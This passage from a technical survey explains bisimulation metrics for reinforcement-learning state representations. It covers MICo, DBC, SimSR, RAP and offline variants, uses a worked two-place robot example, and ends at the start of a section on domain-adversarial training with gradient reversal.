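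A bisimulation relation separates two states if their rewards or transition probabilities differ at all. Suppose the robot's reward at L is 0.01 when the wall is red and still 0 when it is blue. L-red and L-blue then belong in different groups. So do R-red and R-blue, because "switch" leads from R-red to L-red and from R-blue to L-blue. A difference of 0.01 in one reward therefore leaves only the identity relation, which groups no two states together.

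Ferns and colleagues give an example of two states that give no reward themselves but can lead to a state that does. The two are bisimilar only if they lead there with exactly the same probability, and probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly.

With continuous states, exact grouping may not merge any states. In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) describe a problem whose state is a number s between 0 and 1. One action gives a reward of s and leaves the state unchanged. The other gives 1 − s and moves to a random point. No two points have the same rewards, so each forms its own group, although 0.50 and 0.51 are nearly interchangeable. The metric gives two points x and y the distance |x − y|/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for 0.50 and 0.51 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

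### The definition, term by term

The bisimulation metric d is the solution of

d(s,t) = max_a [ c_R |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + c_T W(d)(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward when the agent takes action a in both states, and it replaces the condition that rewards be equal. The second term measures how far apart the resulting distributions over next states are, and replaces the condition on transition probabilities. The maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most. The weights c_R and c_T are usually 1 and γ, as they are from here on. Using 1 − γ and γ instead multiplies every distance by 1 − γ, which keeps distances between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie in that range.

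W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance. It is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution, P, into another, Q:

W(d)(P,Q) = min_λ Σ λ(x,y) d(x,y), summed over all pairs of states x and y

Here λ is a transport plan that moves an amount λ(x,y) of probability from x to y. The total leaving x must be P(x), and the total arriving at y must be Q(y). This is usually pictured as moving a pile of sand to fill a hole, where d(x,y) is the work needed to carry one unit of sand from x to y. Suppose P puts 0.9 on R and 0.1 on L, while Q puts 0.8 on R and 0.2 on L. If L and R are 10 apart, the plan that takes the least work moves 0.1 from R to L, which takes 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of work.

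Moving probability between states at distance zero adds nothing to W(d)(P,Q). Ferns and colleagues prove that W(d)(P,Q) is zero exactly when P and Q give the same total probability to every group of states at distance zero from each other, which is the second condition of a bisimulation relation.

A simpler measure, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of states. Applied to the robot's raw states, it would treat arriving at L-red and arriving at L-blue as completely different outcomes. Ferns and colleagues tested a version that compares the probabilities P and Q assign to bisimulation groups instead. On a grid of 25 cells, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the Wasserstein version. At high discounts, however, raising the permitted distance within a cluster caused an abrupt change from merging no cells to merging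 all of them.

### Distances for the two-place robot

Each of the robot's actions leads to one definite next state. In that case the Wasserstein distance is simply the distance between the two next states, as Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, points out. Take L and R with walls of any colour. "Stay" leaves the robot where it is in both cases, and "switch" exchanges the two places. With either action the rewards differ by 1 and the next states are again one L and one R, so

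d(L,R) = 1 + 0.9 d(L,R), which gives d(L,R) = 10

L-red and L-blue have equal rewards, and any action leads to another pair of states that share a place and differ in colour. The same is true of R-red and R-blue. If x is the larger of the distances within these two pairs, then x = 0.9x, so x = 0. The metric therefore distinguishes places but not colours.

The small reward that broke the exact relation also changes the metric only slightly. With the extra 0.01 at L-red, the distance from L-red to L-blue becomes 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the distance from R-red to R-blue becomes 0.09. L and R are still about 10 apart. In general, Ferns and colleagues showed that changing each reward by at most ε changes each distance by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

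### Why there is exactly one solution

Because d appears on both sides of its definition, it is not obvious that a solution exists or is unique. The right-hand side takes a candidate distance and returns a new one. Suppose two candidates differ by at most m on every pair of states. The reward term is the same for both. Any transport plan moves one unit of probability in total, so the average distance it moves probability differs by at most m between the two candidates. After the discount, the two new distances differ by at most γm.

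There can therefore be only one solution. The operation leaves a solution unchanged, so the largest gap m between any two solutions would have to satisfy m ≤ γm, which is possible only if m = 0. The same shrinking makes repeated applications of the operation converge to the solution from any starting point. For the robot, if all distances start at zero, d(L,R) goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and comes within 0.01 of 10 after 66 rounds.

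Each round requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the computation needed in practice grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, multiplied by the number of actions. The calculation also requires the true transition probabilities, and methods that estimate the metric from sampled transitions are generally biased. Exact calculation is therefore infeasible for images.

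### What the distance guarantees

The main guarantee is a bound on differences in optimal value:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t)

The bound holds when c_R is 1 and c_T is at least γ. The proof compares the rounds above with value iteration, the standard procedure for computing optimal values, which also starts from zero. Suppose that after n rounds no two states differ in value by more than their distance. A transport plan pairs up the possible next states, and the states in each pair differ in value by at most the distance between them. The expected values of the next states therefore differ by at most the expected distance between paired states. Adding the difference in reward gives the same inequality after n + 1 rounds, so it also holds in the limit.

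The bound also limits the error in optimal value from merging states that are only approximately equivalent. If every state in a cluster lies within ε of a chosen central state, and the merged problem uses the cluster's average rewards and transitions, the optimal value of the cluster differs from that of each member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 1.

For the two-place robot, the bound is loose. The optimal values are 10 at R and 9 at L, a difference of 1, but the distance is 10. This is the difference in returns if the robot stayed put forever, earning 10 at R and nothing at L. An optimal robot switches at L and stays at R, but the metric only compares each action with the same action in the other state. The distance would still be 10 if a third action, "go to R", took the robot to R in one step from anywhere. That action would be optimal in every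 state, but the metric takes the maximum over actions, and "stay" would still give the largest difference.

Castro shows that this pessimism has no limit. Two states can have the same optimal value but be arbitrarily far apart when their best actions have different names. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden address the naming problem with a metric that matches actions by what they do, and they prove a tighter bound on optimal values. Their metric would match "switch" at L with "stay" at R, since both lead to R, and "stay" at L with "switch" at R, so L and R would be 1 apart. It still takes the worst case over the matched actions.

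In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) use Theorem 1 of *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* to argue that the groups at distance zero correspond to the causal ancestors of the reward. They conclude that an encoder whose distances match the metric will work for new tasks whose rewards depend on a subset of these ancestors. An encoder trained for walking should therefore work for running but not for picking up objects, because objects do not affect the reward for walking.

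This conclusion does not hold in general, because the metric can merge different values of a causal ancestor. For example, a dial might keep its setting for the whole episode, with a reward equal to the square of the setting. The dial is a causal ancestor of the reward, but the settings 2 and −2 are at distance zero. An encoder that matched the metric would give them the same output, so it would be useless for a second task that rewarded only positive settings.

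### Comparing states under one policy

Castro removes the maximum by considering only what a given policy π does. Let R^π(s) be the expected immediate reward in state s when π chooses the action, and P^π(·|s) the resulting distribution over next states. The policy-dependent bisimulation metric is the solution of

d^π(s,t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W(d^π)(P^π(·|s), P^π(·|t))

The robot may now take different actions in the two states. Under the optimal policy, the robot at L switches and the robot at R stays, so both are at R one step later, and d^π(L,R) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. This equals the difference between the optimal values. Castro proves that |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s,t) for any policy. Dropping the maximum also makes the metric usable with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, because taking the maximum would mean comparing infinitely many actions.

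In exchange, the metric no longer bounds differences in optimal value unless π is optimal. For example, the robot's world could also have a dead end, a third place with no reward where neither action has any effect. Under a policy that always stays, the robot earns nothing at L or in the dead end, so the distance between them is zero. But their optimal values are 9 and 0, and the original metric puts them 9 apart. An encoder that matched this policy's distances would give both places the same representation, even though they must be distinguished under a better policy.

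The policy-dependent metric can also separate colours. Suppose the policy stays when the wall is red and switches when it is blue. From L-red the robot stays at L-red, and from L-blue it goes to R-blue. On the following step the rewards differ by 1, and the blue robot returns to L. Therefore

d^π(L-red, L-blue) = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 d^π(L-red, L-blue)) = 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.7

R-red and R-blue are the same distance apart. These distances accurately describe the policy, whose value is 0 at L-red and about 4.7 at L-blue because the robot never leaves L when the wall is red. The original metric gives L-red and L-blue a distance of zero, so it does not bound differences in value under this policy.

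Luo and colleagues point out that a state abstraction that preserves rewards and transitions need not preserve action values under policies that depend on the distractors. This contradicts the classical ranking of abstractions, according to which such an abstraction preserves the value of every action under every policy. Under the colour-dependent policy, a first "switch" is worth 9 at L-red and about 4.7 at L-blue, although the two states are bisimilar.

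### When the metric provably ignores distractors

For the original metric, Luo and colleagues prove that in any exogenous block MDP, two images with the same task state s are at distance zero, whatever their noise n. The proof starts with all distances at zero and shows that these pairs stay at zero in every round. Their rewards are equal because the reward depends only on s and the action. For the transitions, one can choose a transport plan that pairs only next images with the same task state, whatever their noise. Those pairs were at distance zero in the previous round, so the transport distance is also zero. The proof requires the task state to move independently of the noise but allows the noise to depend on the task, so it also covers the relaxed block MDP, including the lamp that turns on when the robot first visits R.

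The same proof works for the policy-dependent metric if the policy is noise-free. Two images with the same task state then have the same action probabilities, so the plan can pair identical actions and identical next task states. This step fails if the policy is not noise-free, as it did for the robot that stayed on red and switched on blue.

That robot had a bad policy, but Luo and colleagues show that even an optimal policy can depend on noise. If two actions are equally good in the long run, an optimal policy may take one when the wall is red and the other when it is blue. If the actions' immediate rewards differ, the distance between the two images is non-zero.

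The original two-place robot has only one best action in each place, so its optimal policy is noise-free. But suppose that at R it can also "save", which gives no reward on that step and 19/9 (about 2.11) on the next, after which the robot is at R again. Saving is exactly as good as staying, since 0.9 × (19/9 + 0.9 × 10) = 10. Now consider an optimal policy that stays on red and saves on blue. The rewards differ by 1 on the first step and by 10/9 on the second, and then the cycle repeats:

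d^π(R-red, R-blue) = 1 + 0.9 × 10/9 + 0.81 d^π(R-red, R-blue) = 2/0.19 ≈ 10.5

The two states each have a value of 10 and differ only in colour. L-red and R-red are different places but are just 1 apart under the same policy.

The condition is awkward for an agent that learns its encoder and policy together. If the encoder discards colour, any policy using its output is noise-free, and states that differ only in colour have distance zero. But the policy may react to colour if the encoder retains it, and the distances will then favour an encoder that keeps colour. The theorem does not guarantee that training will lead from the second case to the first.

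### The MICo distance

The policy-dependent metric still requires a search for the cheapest transport plan. Castro and colleagues replace the search with one fixed plan, in which the two next states are drawn independently of each other. They call the result MICo, for "matching under independent couplings":

U^π(s,t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ E[U^π(s',t')], with s' from P^π(·|s) and t' from P^π(·|t), drawn independently

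This equation has a unique solution for the same reason as before. The solution equals the expected discounted sum of reward differences between two independent copies of the agent, one starting in s and the other in t. The value bound |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ U^π(s,t) still holds, and computation time grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states instead of the fifth.

The greater advantage is that MICo can be learned from experience. Given one transition from s to s' with reward r and another from t to t' with reward q, the update is

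U(s,t) ← (1 − α) U(s,t) + α (|r − q| + γ U(s',t'))

where α is a step size. This is an ordinary method for estimating values, applied to pairs of states. Castro and colleagues prove that it converges to the exact distance if every pair keeps being updated, the step sizes shrink suitably, and rewards depend only on the state. The last condition matters because a random policy may pick differently rewarded actions in the same state, and the average of |r − q| is then larger than the difference between the average rewards.

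Because the two copies are independent, a state can be at a non-zero distance from itself. Let the robot toss a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or switch. Two copies that both start at R earn the same reward on the first step, but after that they are in different places half the time. If u is the distance between two copies in the same place and v the distance between copies in different places, then

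u = 0.9 × (u + v)/2 and v = 1 + 0.9 × (u + v)/2

so u = 4.5 and v = 5.5. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by pairing each outcome of one copy with the same outcome of the other.

| States compared, under the coin-tossing policy | Difference in value | Policy-dependent metric | MICo distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-red and itself | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| R-red and R-blue | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| R-red and L-red | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |

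Castro and colleagues call such a distance a diffuse metric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but self-distances may be positive. Colour still makes no difference, since R-blue is exactly as far from R-red as R-red is from itself. The same holds for any noise-free policy in an exogenous block MDP. But a distance of zero no longer identifies equivalent states, and the usual distances between vectors cannot reproduce the self-distance of 4.5 because they are zero from a point to itself.

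If both the policy and the transitions are deterministic, two copies that start in the same state always move to the same next state. Self-distances are then zero, and MICo equals the policy-dependent metric. The MICo distance between L-red and L-blue is therefore also 4.7 under the policy that stays on red and switches on blue.

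## Training an encoder on bisimulation distances

Nobody can calculate a bisimulation metric for camera images in advance, so an agent has to learn the distances and the encoder together. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang and colleagues do this with Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains the encoder so that the distance between the representations of two images approximates the images' distance under the policy-dependent bisimulation metric.

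### The DBC algorithm

The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million of them. After each step it draws 128 stored transitions and shuffles a copy of the batch, which pairs each transition i with a random partner j. The encoder's loss for a pair is

J = (‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂(·|z̄_i,a_i), P̂(·|z̄_j,a_j)))²

Here z_i is the representation of image i, a vector of 50 numbers, and ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two such vectors. P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The loss is zero when the distance between two representations equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next representations. This condition has the same form as the equation that defines the policy-dependent metric.

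The model's prediction is a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. This makes the search for a transport plan unnecessary, because the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians has a simple formula:

W₂² = ‖μ_i − μ_j‖₂² + ‖Σ_i^{1/2} − Σ_j^{1/2}‖_F²

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the means, and the second compares how spread out the predictions are. Unlike the Wasserstein distance in the original metric, W₂ averages squared distances and then takes the square root.

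The bar over z marks a stopped gradient, so training treats the predicted part of the loss as a constant. Each update therefore moves the current distance towards the target, much as a critic's update moves its value estimate towards the reward plus the next value.

Suppose the two-place robot's policy is always to stay, the discount is 0.9, and the encoder outputs one number for place and one for colour. L and R are 10 apart in the first number, and red and blue are 2 apart in the second. L-red and L-blue have equal rewards and their next representations are again 2 apart, so their target distance is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once the encoder matches that, the next target is 1.62, and the gap between the colours shrinks towards zero. L and R in front of the same wall have a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the distance between them doesn't change. With the discount of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues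 used, each round would remove only 1% of the gap between colours.

Training updates the policy, the encoder and the transition model in turn, because a single combined loss was less stable. The policy update is the same as in SAC, except that the critic's loss also trains the encoder.

### Tests with moving circles, videos and driving

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine DeepMind Control tasks with 10 random seeds and three kinds of background: the plain original, drifting coloured circles, and clips from Kinetics, a collection of videos of people. They compared it with methods including SLAC, which learns by reconstruction, and DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next output. Two other methods kept DBC's architecture but replaced its loss, one with a reconstruction loss and the other with a contrastive loss, which trains an encoder to pick out the true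 future observation from among others.

SLAC was generally the best on plain backgrounds. When the circles were added, DBC's returns changed little, while those of the other methods began to fall. With the videos, DBC did substantially better than the rest. An agent trained with circles also coped with videos it had never seen, and an encoder trained on walking was useful for standing and running. To see what the encoder had kept, Zhang and colleagues averaged the pixels of 10 images with neighbouring representations. The robot came out sharp and the background blurred because the images showed the same pose against different backgrounds.

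These were strong results for 2020. However, Luo and colleagues point out that this line of work mostly used grayscale videos, and DBC came last in their later comparison of seven methods.

The driving test used CARLA, a simulator with realistic images. The agent had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles, and it saw the road through five roof cameras covering 300 degrees. Its reward was the distance gained, minus penalties for collisions and steering. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps. The training curves come from 3 seeds.

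| Method | Drives that reached 100 m | Average distance | Average crash intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12% | 123 m | 4,604 |
| DeepMDP | 17% | 107 m | 1,958 |
| DBC | 24% | 179 m | 2,673 |

DBC drove furthest, averaging 179 m, although DeepMDP had milder crashes. None of the three methods drove competently. Three quarters of DBC's drives ended before 100 m, so the remaining quarter must have averaged over 400 m.

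### Where the loss departs from the theory

The bound on value differences and the proof that states differing only in distractors have distance zero both apply to the exact metric. DBC's loss replaces most parts of that metric with something easier to compute.

The policy-dependent metric describes the current policy, but as Luo and colleagues note, the replay buffer also holds transitions from earlier policies. The learned distances therefore describe a mixture of policies, and even if the current one is noise-free, some earlier ones may have reacted to the wall's colour.

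Chen and Pan's *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning* analyses a second gap, caused by using sampled rewards. As in MICo's updates, the average difference between sampled rewards can exceed the difference between expected rewards. If a random policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two identical states, the expected rewards are equal, but the sampled rewards differ by 0.5 on average. Chen and Pan prove that the resulting distance gives a looser bound on value differences. The gap closes only if the policy is deterministic or the reward does not depend on the action, but SAC's policies are random by design.

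Sampled actions do the same to the transition term, and the effect on distractors can be severe. Under the two-place robot's coin-tossing policy, the exact metric puts R-red and R-blue at distance 0, and L and R at distance 1. But the loss may pair a robot that stays at R-red with one that switches from R-blue to L-blue, and the target for that pair is positive. If the encoder is flexible enough to match the average targets, and the same distance is used throughout, training would settle at a distance of 4.5 between R-red and R-blue but only 1.8 between R-red and L-red. The second distance is smaller because two robots in front of red walls can arrive at the same image, which is at distance 0 from itself, while robots in front of different-coloured walls never can. The encoder would thus separate colours more widely than places.

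In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) note two problems with DBC's use of W₂. DBC compares representations using the L1 distance but compares predictions using the Euclidean distance. Also, earlier work proved that a unique metric exists for a different Wasserstein distance. With W₂, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong can guarantee one only if both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

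The recursion amplifies errors in the learned transition model. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the error in value that results from merging states with nearby representations. With the usual weights, this bound includes the model's worst error multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 for a discount of 0.9 and 19,800 for a discount of 0.99. These are worst cases, but with factors this large, the bound guarantees little when the model is imperfect.

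The critic's loss trains the encoder along with the metric loss, and Luo and colleagues found that DBC's published code also trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next output. A high return therefore does not show that the bisimulation distances produced it.

### Collapse when rewards are rare

Suppose that every reward in the buffer is zero and that the encoder maps every image to the same vector. The distance between any two representations is then zero, and so is the difference in reward. The next representation is always that same vector, so the model predicts it for both transitions, and W₂ is zero as well. The loss is

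J = (0 − 0 − γ × 0)² = 0

When every reward in the training data is the same, an encoder that maps all images to one representation reduces the bisimulation loss to zero, its minimum, even though it discards everything in the image. The losses for predicting rewards and the next representation do not prevent this, because they can also be zero with a constant encoder.

More accurate estimation would not help, because if a policy never reaches a reward, the correct distance between any two states is zero, as it was between L and the dead end. A collapse can also sustain itself, because DBC's policy takes the encoder's output as its input. A policy that receives the same input in every state cannot learn to walk towards a reward, and without rewards, training has no signal to separate the representations. The convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the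 policy continuously improves.

Rewards need not be absent altogether for this to matter. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that, with deterministic transitions, the average distance between two states drawn from the policy's long-run experience is

average distance = average difference in reward / (1 − γ)

If a robot always stays put and half of its experience is at R, two random states differ in reward half the time, and with a discount of 0.9 their average distance is 5. If only 1% of its experience is at R, the average distance is about 0.2, and training pulls together the representations of nearly all the pairs in a batch.

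### Unbounded growth

The opposite failure comes from the transition model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two states can be more than 1/(1 − γ) apart in the exact metric, which is 100 for a discount of 0.99. Nothing in DBC's loss enforces this limit. If the model overestimates the distance between next representations by 2%, the target for a pair at distance D is

|r_i − r_j| + 0.99 × 1.02 D ≈ |r_i − r_j| + 1.01 D

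This target is always larger than D, so each round of training pushes the pair further apart and makes the next target larger again. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed such growth on a sparse-reward version of cartpole, where DBC diverged.

One remedy is to cap the length of every representation and prediction at half the largest distance that the exact metric allows, scaling any longer vector back to that length. Later comparisons call this version DBC-normed. The cap stops representations from growing but doesn't prevent collapse, since an encoder that maps every observation to the same vector can still satisfy it.

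Two further objectives are meant to keep the encoder from collapsing. The first gives the agent a bonus reward when the transition model predicts badly, which encourages exploration and creates differences in reward that the metric can use. The bonus only helps before the collapse is complete, because a fully collapsed encoder makes every prediction perfect. The second objective, inverse dynamics, is to predict the action from the representations before and after it. A constant encoder fails at this because those representations are the same whether the action was "stay" or "switch". If the policy ignores colour, colour does not help predict the action, so this objective does not encourage the encoder to keep such distractors.

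The tests used 10 seeds on simple tasks whose observations were lists of numbers, with random numbers appended as distractors. In one cartpole task, the agent earned rewards only within 1% of the usual range of pole angles. DBC failed this task even without distractors, while plain SAC solved it without distractors but failed with many. Limiting the length immediately improved DBC, and adding the exploration bonus let it solve the task even with distractors. On a mountain-car task with very rare rewards, no method learned anything without the bonus, and DBC with the bonus but no length limit was unstable.

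Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also tested two image tasks with 5 seeds. On cartpole swing-up with sparse rewards and natural videos in the background, DBC made no progress, while the modified method learned the task and started improving sooner than SAC. On cheetah without distractors, the modified method scored far above DBC but slightly below SAC. They acknowledge that they had to set the weights of the two added objectives by trial and error, and that the representations sometimes all end up near the maximum length.

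### SimSR: representations of equal length

Zang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimSR*, build the length limit into the distance itself. SimSR scales every representation to length 1 and measures the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For images x and y with next images x' and y', the target is

|r_x − r_y| + γ (1 − cos(φ(x'), φ(y')))

Like MICo, SimSR avoids W₂ by taking one next state for each of the two images and measuring the distance between those states. The basic version encodes the next images in the buffer, while the full version samples next states from one of several learned transition models. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target to keep the target steady.

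Zang and colleagues argue that the cosine distance prevents collapse, because an image is always at distance zero from itself. At the exact solution, two images can then share a representation only if they have the same value. But if the agent has seen no rewards, its encoder can still collapse, because mapping every image to the same point on the sphere gives a loss of zero.

The fixed length also limits the distances the encoder can represent. The cosine distance cannot exceed 2, but if the robot always stays put, the bisimulation distance between L and R is 10 at a discount of 0.9, and it could be as high as 100 at a discount of 0.99.

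In tests with 5 seeds, SimSR clearly beat its competitors on three of five DeepMind Control tasks with plain backgrounds and was close to the best on the other two. It also scored highest on three tasks with natural video backgrounds. The scores for DBC and DeepMDP came from the earlier DBC experiments, so those two methods were not rerun under identical conditions. SimSR failed to reach acceptable returns without scaling its embeddings to length 1, but it worked nearly as well with one transition model as with several.

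### RAP: correcting for randomness

Chen and Pan designed the RAP distance to close the gaps that they had identified. It corrects sampled rewards by subtracting their variances. For two independent rewards,

(E[r_i] − E[r_j])² = E[(r_i − r_j)²] − Var(r_i) − Var(r_j)

In the earlier example, where both states pay 0 or 1 at random, the average squared difference is 0.5 and each variance is 0.25, so the corrected difference is zero, as it should be. A learned reward model supplies the variances. To avoid taking the square root of a noisy estimate, the RAP loss compares squares:

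J = ((d(z_i,z_j) − γ d(μ_i,μ_j))² − ((r_i − r_j)² − σ_i² − σ_j²))²

Here μ_i is the predicted mean of the next representation and σ_i² is the predicted variance of the reward.

Using the mean avoids W₂ and sampling next states, but it discards information when transitions are random. Suppose a robot leaving one starting point lands at the left or right end of a corridor with equal probability, and at either end it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. From another starting point it always lands in the middle, where it receives no reward. Its expected position is the same in both cases, so the RAP distance between the starting points is zero, although with a discount factor of 0.9 their values are 9 and 0. This example shows that the distance does not always bound differences in value when transitions are random, contrary to Chen and Pan's claim.

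RAP also allows an image to have a positive distance from itself, so that training does not push similar images apart to reach a positive target. Its distance between vectors x and y is

d(x,y) = ‖x‖₂² + ‖y‖₂² + kθ(x,y)

where θ is the angle between them. Chen and Pan set k to 0.00001, so the metric loss constrains the lengths of the vectors far more than their directions, and the directions are left largely to the other losses.

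On four DeepMind Control tasks with unseen video backgrounds, RAP beat DBC and MICo on every task, averaged over 3 runs. On three of them, it also learned much faster than DrQ, which trains on randomly shifted copies of the images. RAP's lead was widest on Robosuite, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with colours, lighting and camera position changing between episodes. It scored 102 at opening a door, where no other method exceeded 15, and 307 at inserting a peg with two arms, where the next best was DBC with 220. In CARLA with random weather, RAP did better than DBC and MICo but about as well as DrQ. *Approximated Behavioral Metric-based State Projection for Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of distance to agents that learn on separate devices, each with its own local encoder.

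### Learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Several studies found that bisimulation methods did poorly in this setting, although it might seem to suit the policy-dependent metric because the policy that produced the data no longer changes. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor results to missing transitions and the scale of the rewards.

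Suppose a dataset contains one transition from s to s' and one from t to t', both with zero reward, but nothing about what happens after s' or t'. Suppose also that the true distance between s and t is zero. An encoder that places s and t 9 apart, and s' and t' 10 apart, satisfies the equation for this pair, because 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. The loss is zero even though the distance between s and t is wrong by 9. An online agent might visit s' and t' and correct the error, but an offline agent has no data with which to correct it.

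Zang and colleagues respond by weighting errors unequally. The squared error has weight τ when the target is above the current distance and weight 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, this is ordinary training. As τ approaches 1 in a deterministic environment, the learned distance approaches the largest distance that any two recorded actions produce, so it depends only on states with recorded actions.

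That extreme would filter out distractors poorly. If the data contain both actions at every place, it compares "stay" at R-red with "switch" at R-blue and puts the two images 9 apart, nearly as far apart as L and R, which are separated by 10. Zang and colleagues used less extreme values on their state-based tasks, 0.6 for SimSR and 0.7 for MICo, and they report that the choice matters.

Their second change addresses SimSR's mismatch of scale by rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplying their differences by 1 − γ, so that no distance in the exact solution exceeds 1. Without this scaling, SimSR failed on almost all of 12 state-based datasets. With it, SimSR only matched the same offline learner without a pretrained encoder, and it did better only when the unequal weighting was added. MICo, whose distances have no upper limit, performed worse with the scaling.

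On eight image datasets, both changes together raised SimSR's average return from about 440 to about 510, and the unequal weighting raised MICo's from about 340 to about 410. The best competing method averaged about 450. The datasets differ in the skill of the recorded policy, not in their distractors, so they test whether the encoder helps an offline agent but not whether it ignores backgrounds.

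### Refinements of the distance

Later work changes parts of this method. Liao, Zhang and Yu, in *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, return to a metric that does not depend on the current policy, so a poor policy and a poor encoder no longer reinforce each other. *State Chrono Representation for Enhancing Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the comparison beyond single steps to include states further in the future and the rewards accumulated on the way to them.

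*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses collapse by replacing the recorded rewards with predictions from a learned reward model. Its proof that distances do not all become zero assumes that these predictions contain random errors. The errors keep representations apart even when every true reward is zero, but distances that come from errors may not reflect the task. If the errors varied with the colour of the wall, for example, the encoder would separate states by wall colour.

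*PAMD* (2026) examines which distances between representations can reproduce the metric. When the policy and transitions are deterministic, the policy-dependent metric sums the discounted differences in reward, so it is an L1 distance between reward sequences. For example, suppose one state never leads to a reward, and three others each lead to a single reward, at different steps, with a discounted value of 1. The first state is at distance 1 from each of the others, and those are 2 apart. An encoder can reproduce these distances with three coordinates and the L1 distance. No encoder can reproduce them with the straight-line distance, because the first state would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of the other three. *PAMD* therefore replaces the fixed norm or cosine with a structured distance that adapts during training.

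## Adversarial training against a background classifier

Bisimulation distances come from rewards, so an agent that has not yet found a reward cannot learn useful ones. Adversarial training adds a different signal, a label for the environment that each image comes from. A classifier learns to predict this label from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make the prediction fail. The image version of MISA also does this, but some methods rely on adversarial training alone to remove distractors. If the environments differ only in their backgrounds and no classifier can beat chance, the representation contains no information about which of these backgrounds was in the image. Freed and colleagues use an adversarial objective for a different purpose, as an alternative to image reconstruction.

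### Gradient reversal

The technique comes from image recognition. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) trains a network on labelled images from one environment, the source, and unlabelled images from another, the target. In one experiment, the source was 100,000 computer-generated traffic signs and the target was photographs of real ones. The network's encoder turns each image into a vector z, its label predictor uses z to predict which sign the image shows, and its environment classifier uses z to predict whether the image came from the source or the target.

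Let L_y be the label predictor's loss on source images and L_d the environment classifier's loss on all images. The label predictor minimises L_y and the classifier minimises L_d, but the encoder minimises

L_y − λ L_d

where λ is a weight. The encoder therefore learns features that help to recognise the sign and loses features that reveal the environment.

Backpropagation carries the gradient of the classifier's loss backwards through the network, so it would normally train the encoder to help the classifier. Ganin and Lempitsky insert a gradient reversal layer between the two. This layer leaves z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Suppose the classifier would recognise red walls more easily if one entry of z were larger for images with red walls. Ordinary backpropagation would make the encoder increase that entry for those images, but with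 the reversal layer, the encoder decreases it. A single backward pass can therefore train the classifier to identify the environment and the encoder to remove signs of it from z. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes how to use the layer in networks of any architecture.

The table shows the percentage of target images that the network recognised correctly. For the last column, the network trained on labelled target images.

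| Source and target | No adaptation | Gradient reversal | Trained on labelled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits; the same kind of digits blended with photographs | 57.5 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
| Computer-generated numbers; photographed house numbers | 86.7 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| Photographed house numbers; handwritten digits | 59.2 | 71.1 | 99.5 |
| Computer-generated traffic signs; photographed signs | 74.0 | 88.7 | 99.9 |

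The first row is the closest to a distractor problem, because the target adds a cluttered background to a familiar task. Gradient reversal closed more than half of the gap there. Ganin and Lempitsky report that the method failed in the reverse of the third row, where a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers.

### Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, apply gradient reversal to an agent that has to cope with backgrounds it has never seen. Their method, DARL, trains in several environments, each with its own background and label, and uses no images from the test environments. It adds a classifier to SAC with randomly cropped images, a combination known as RAD. The classifier outputs a probability for each training background, and its loss for an image with background y is

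L_D = −ln P(y|z)

The critic's loss L_Q takes the place of the label predictor's loss. The encoder, critic and classifier train together on

L = L_Q + β L_D

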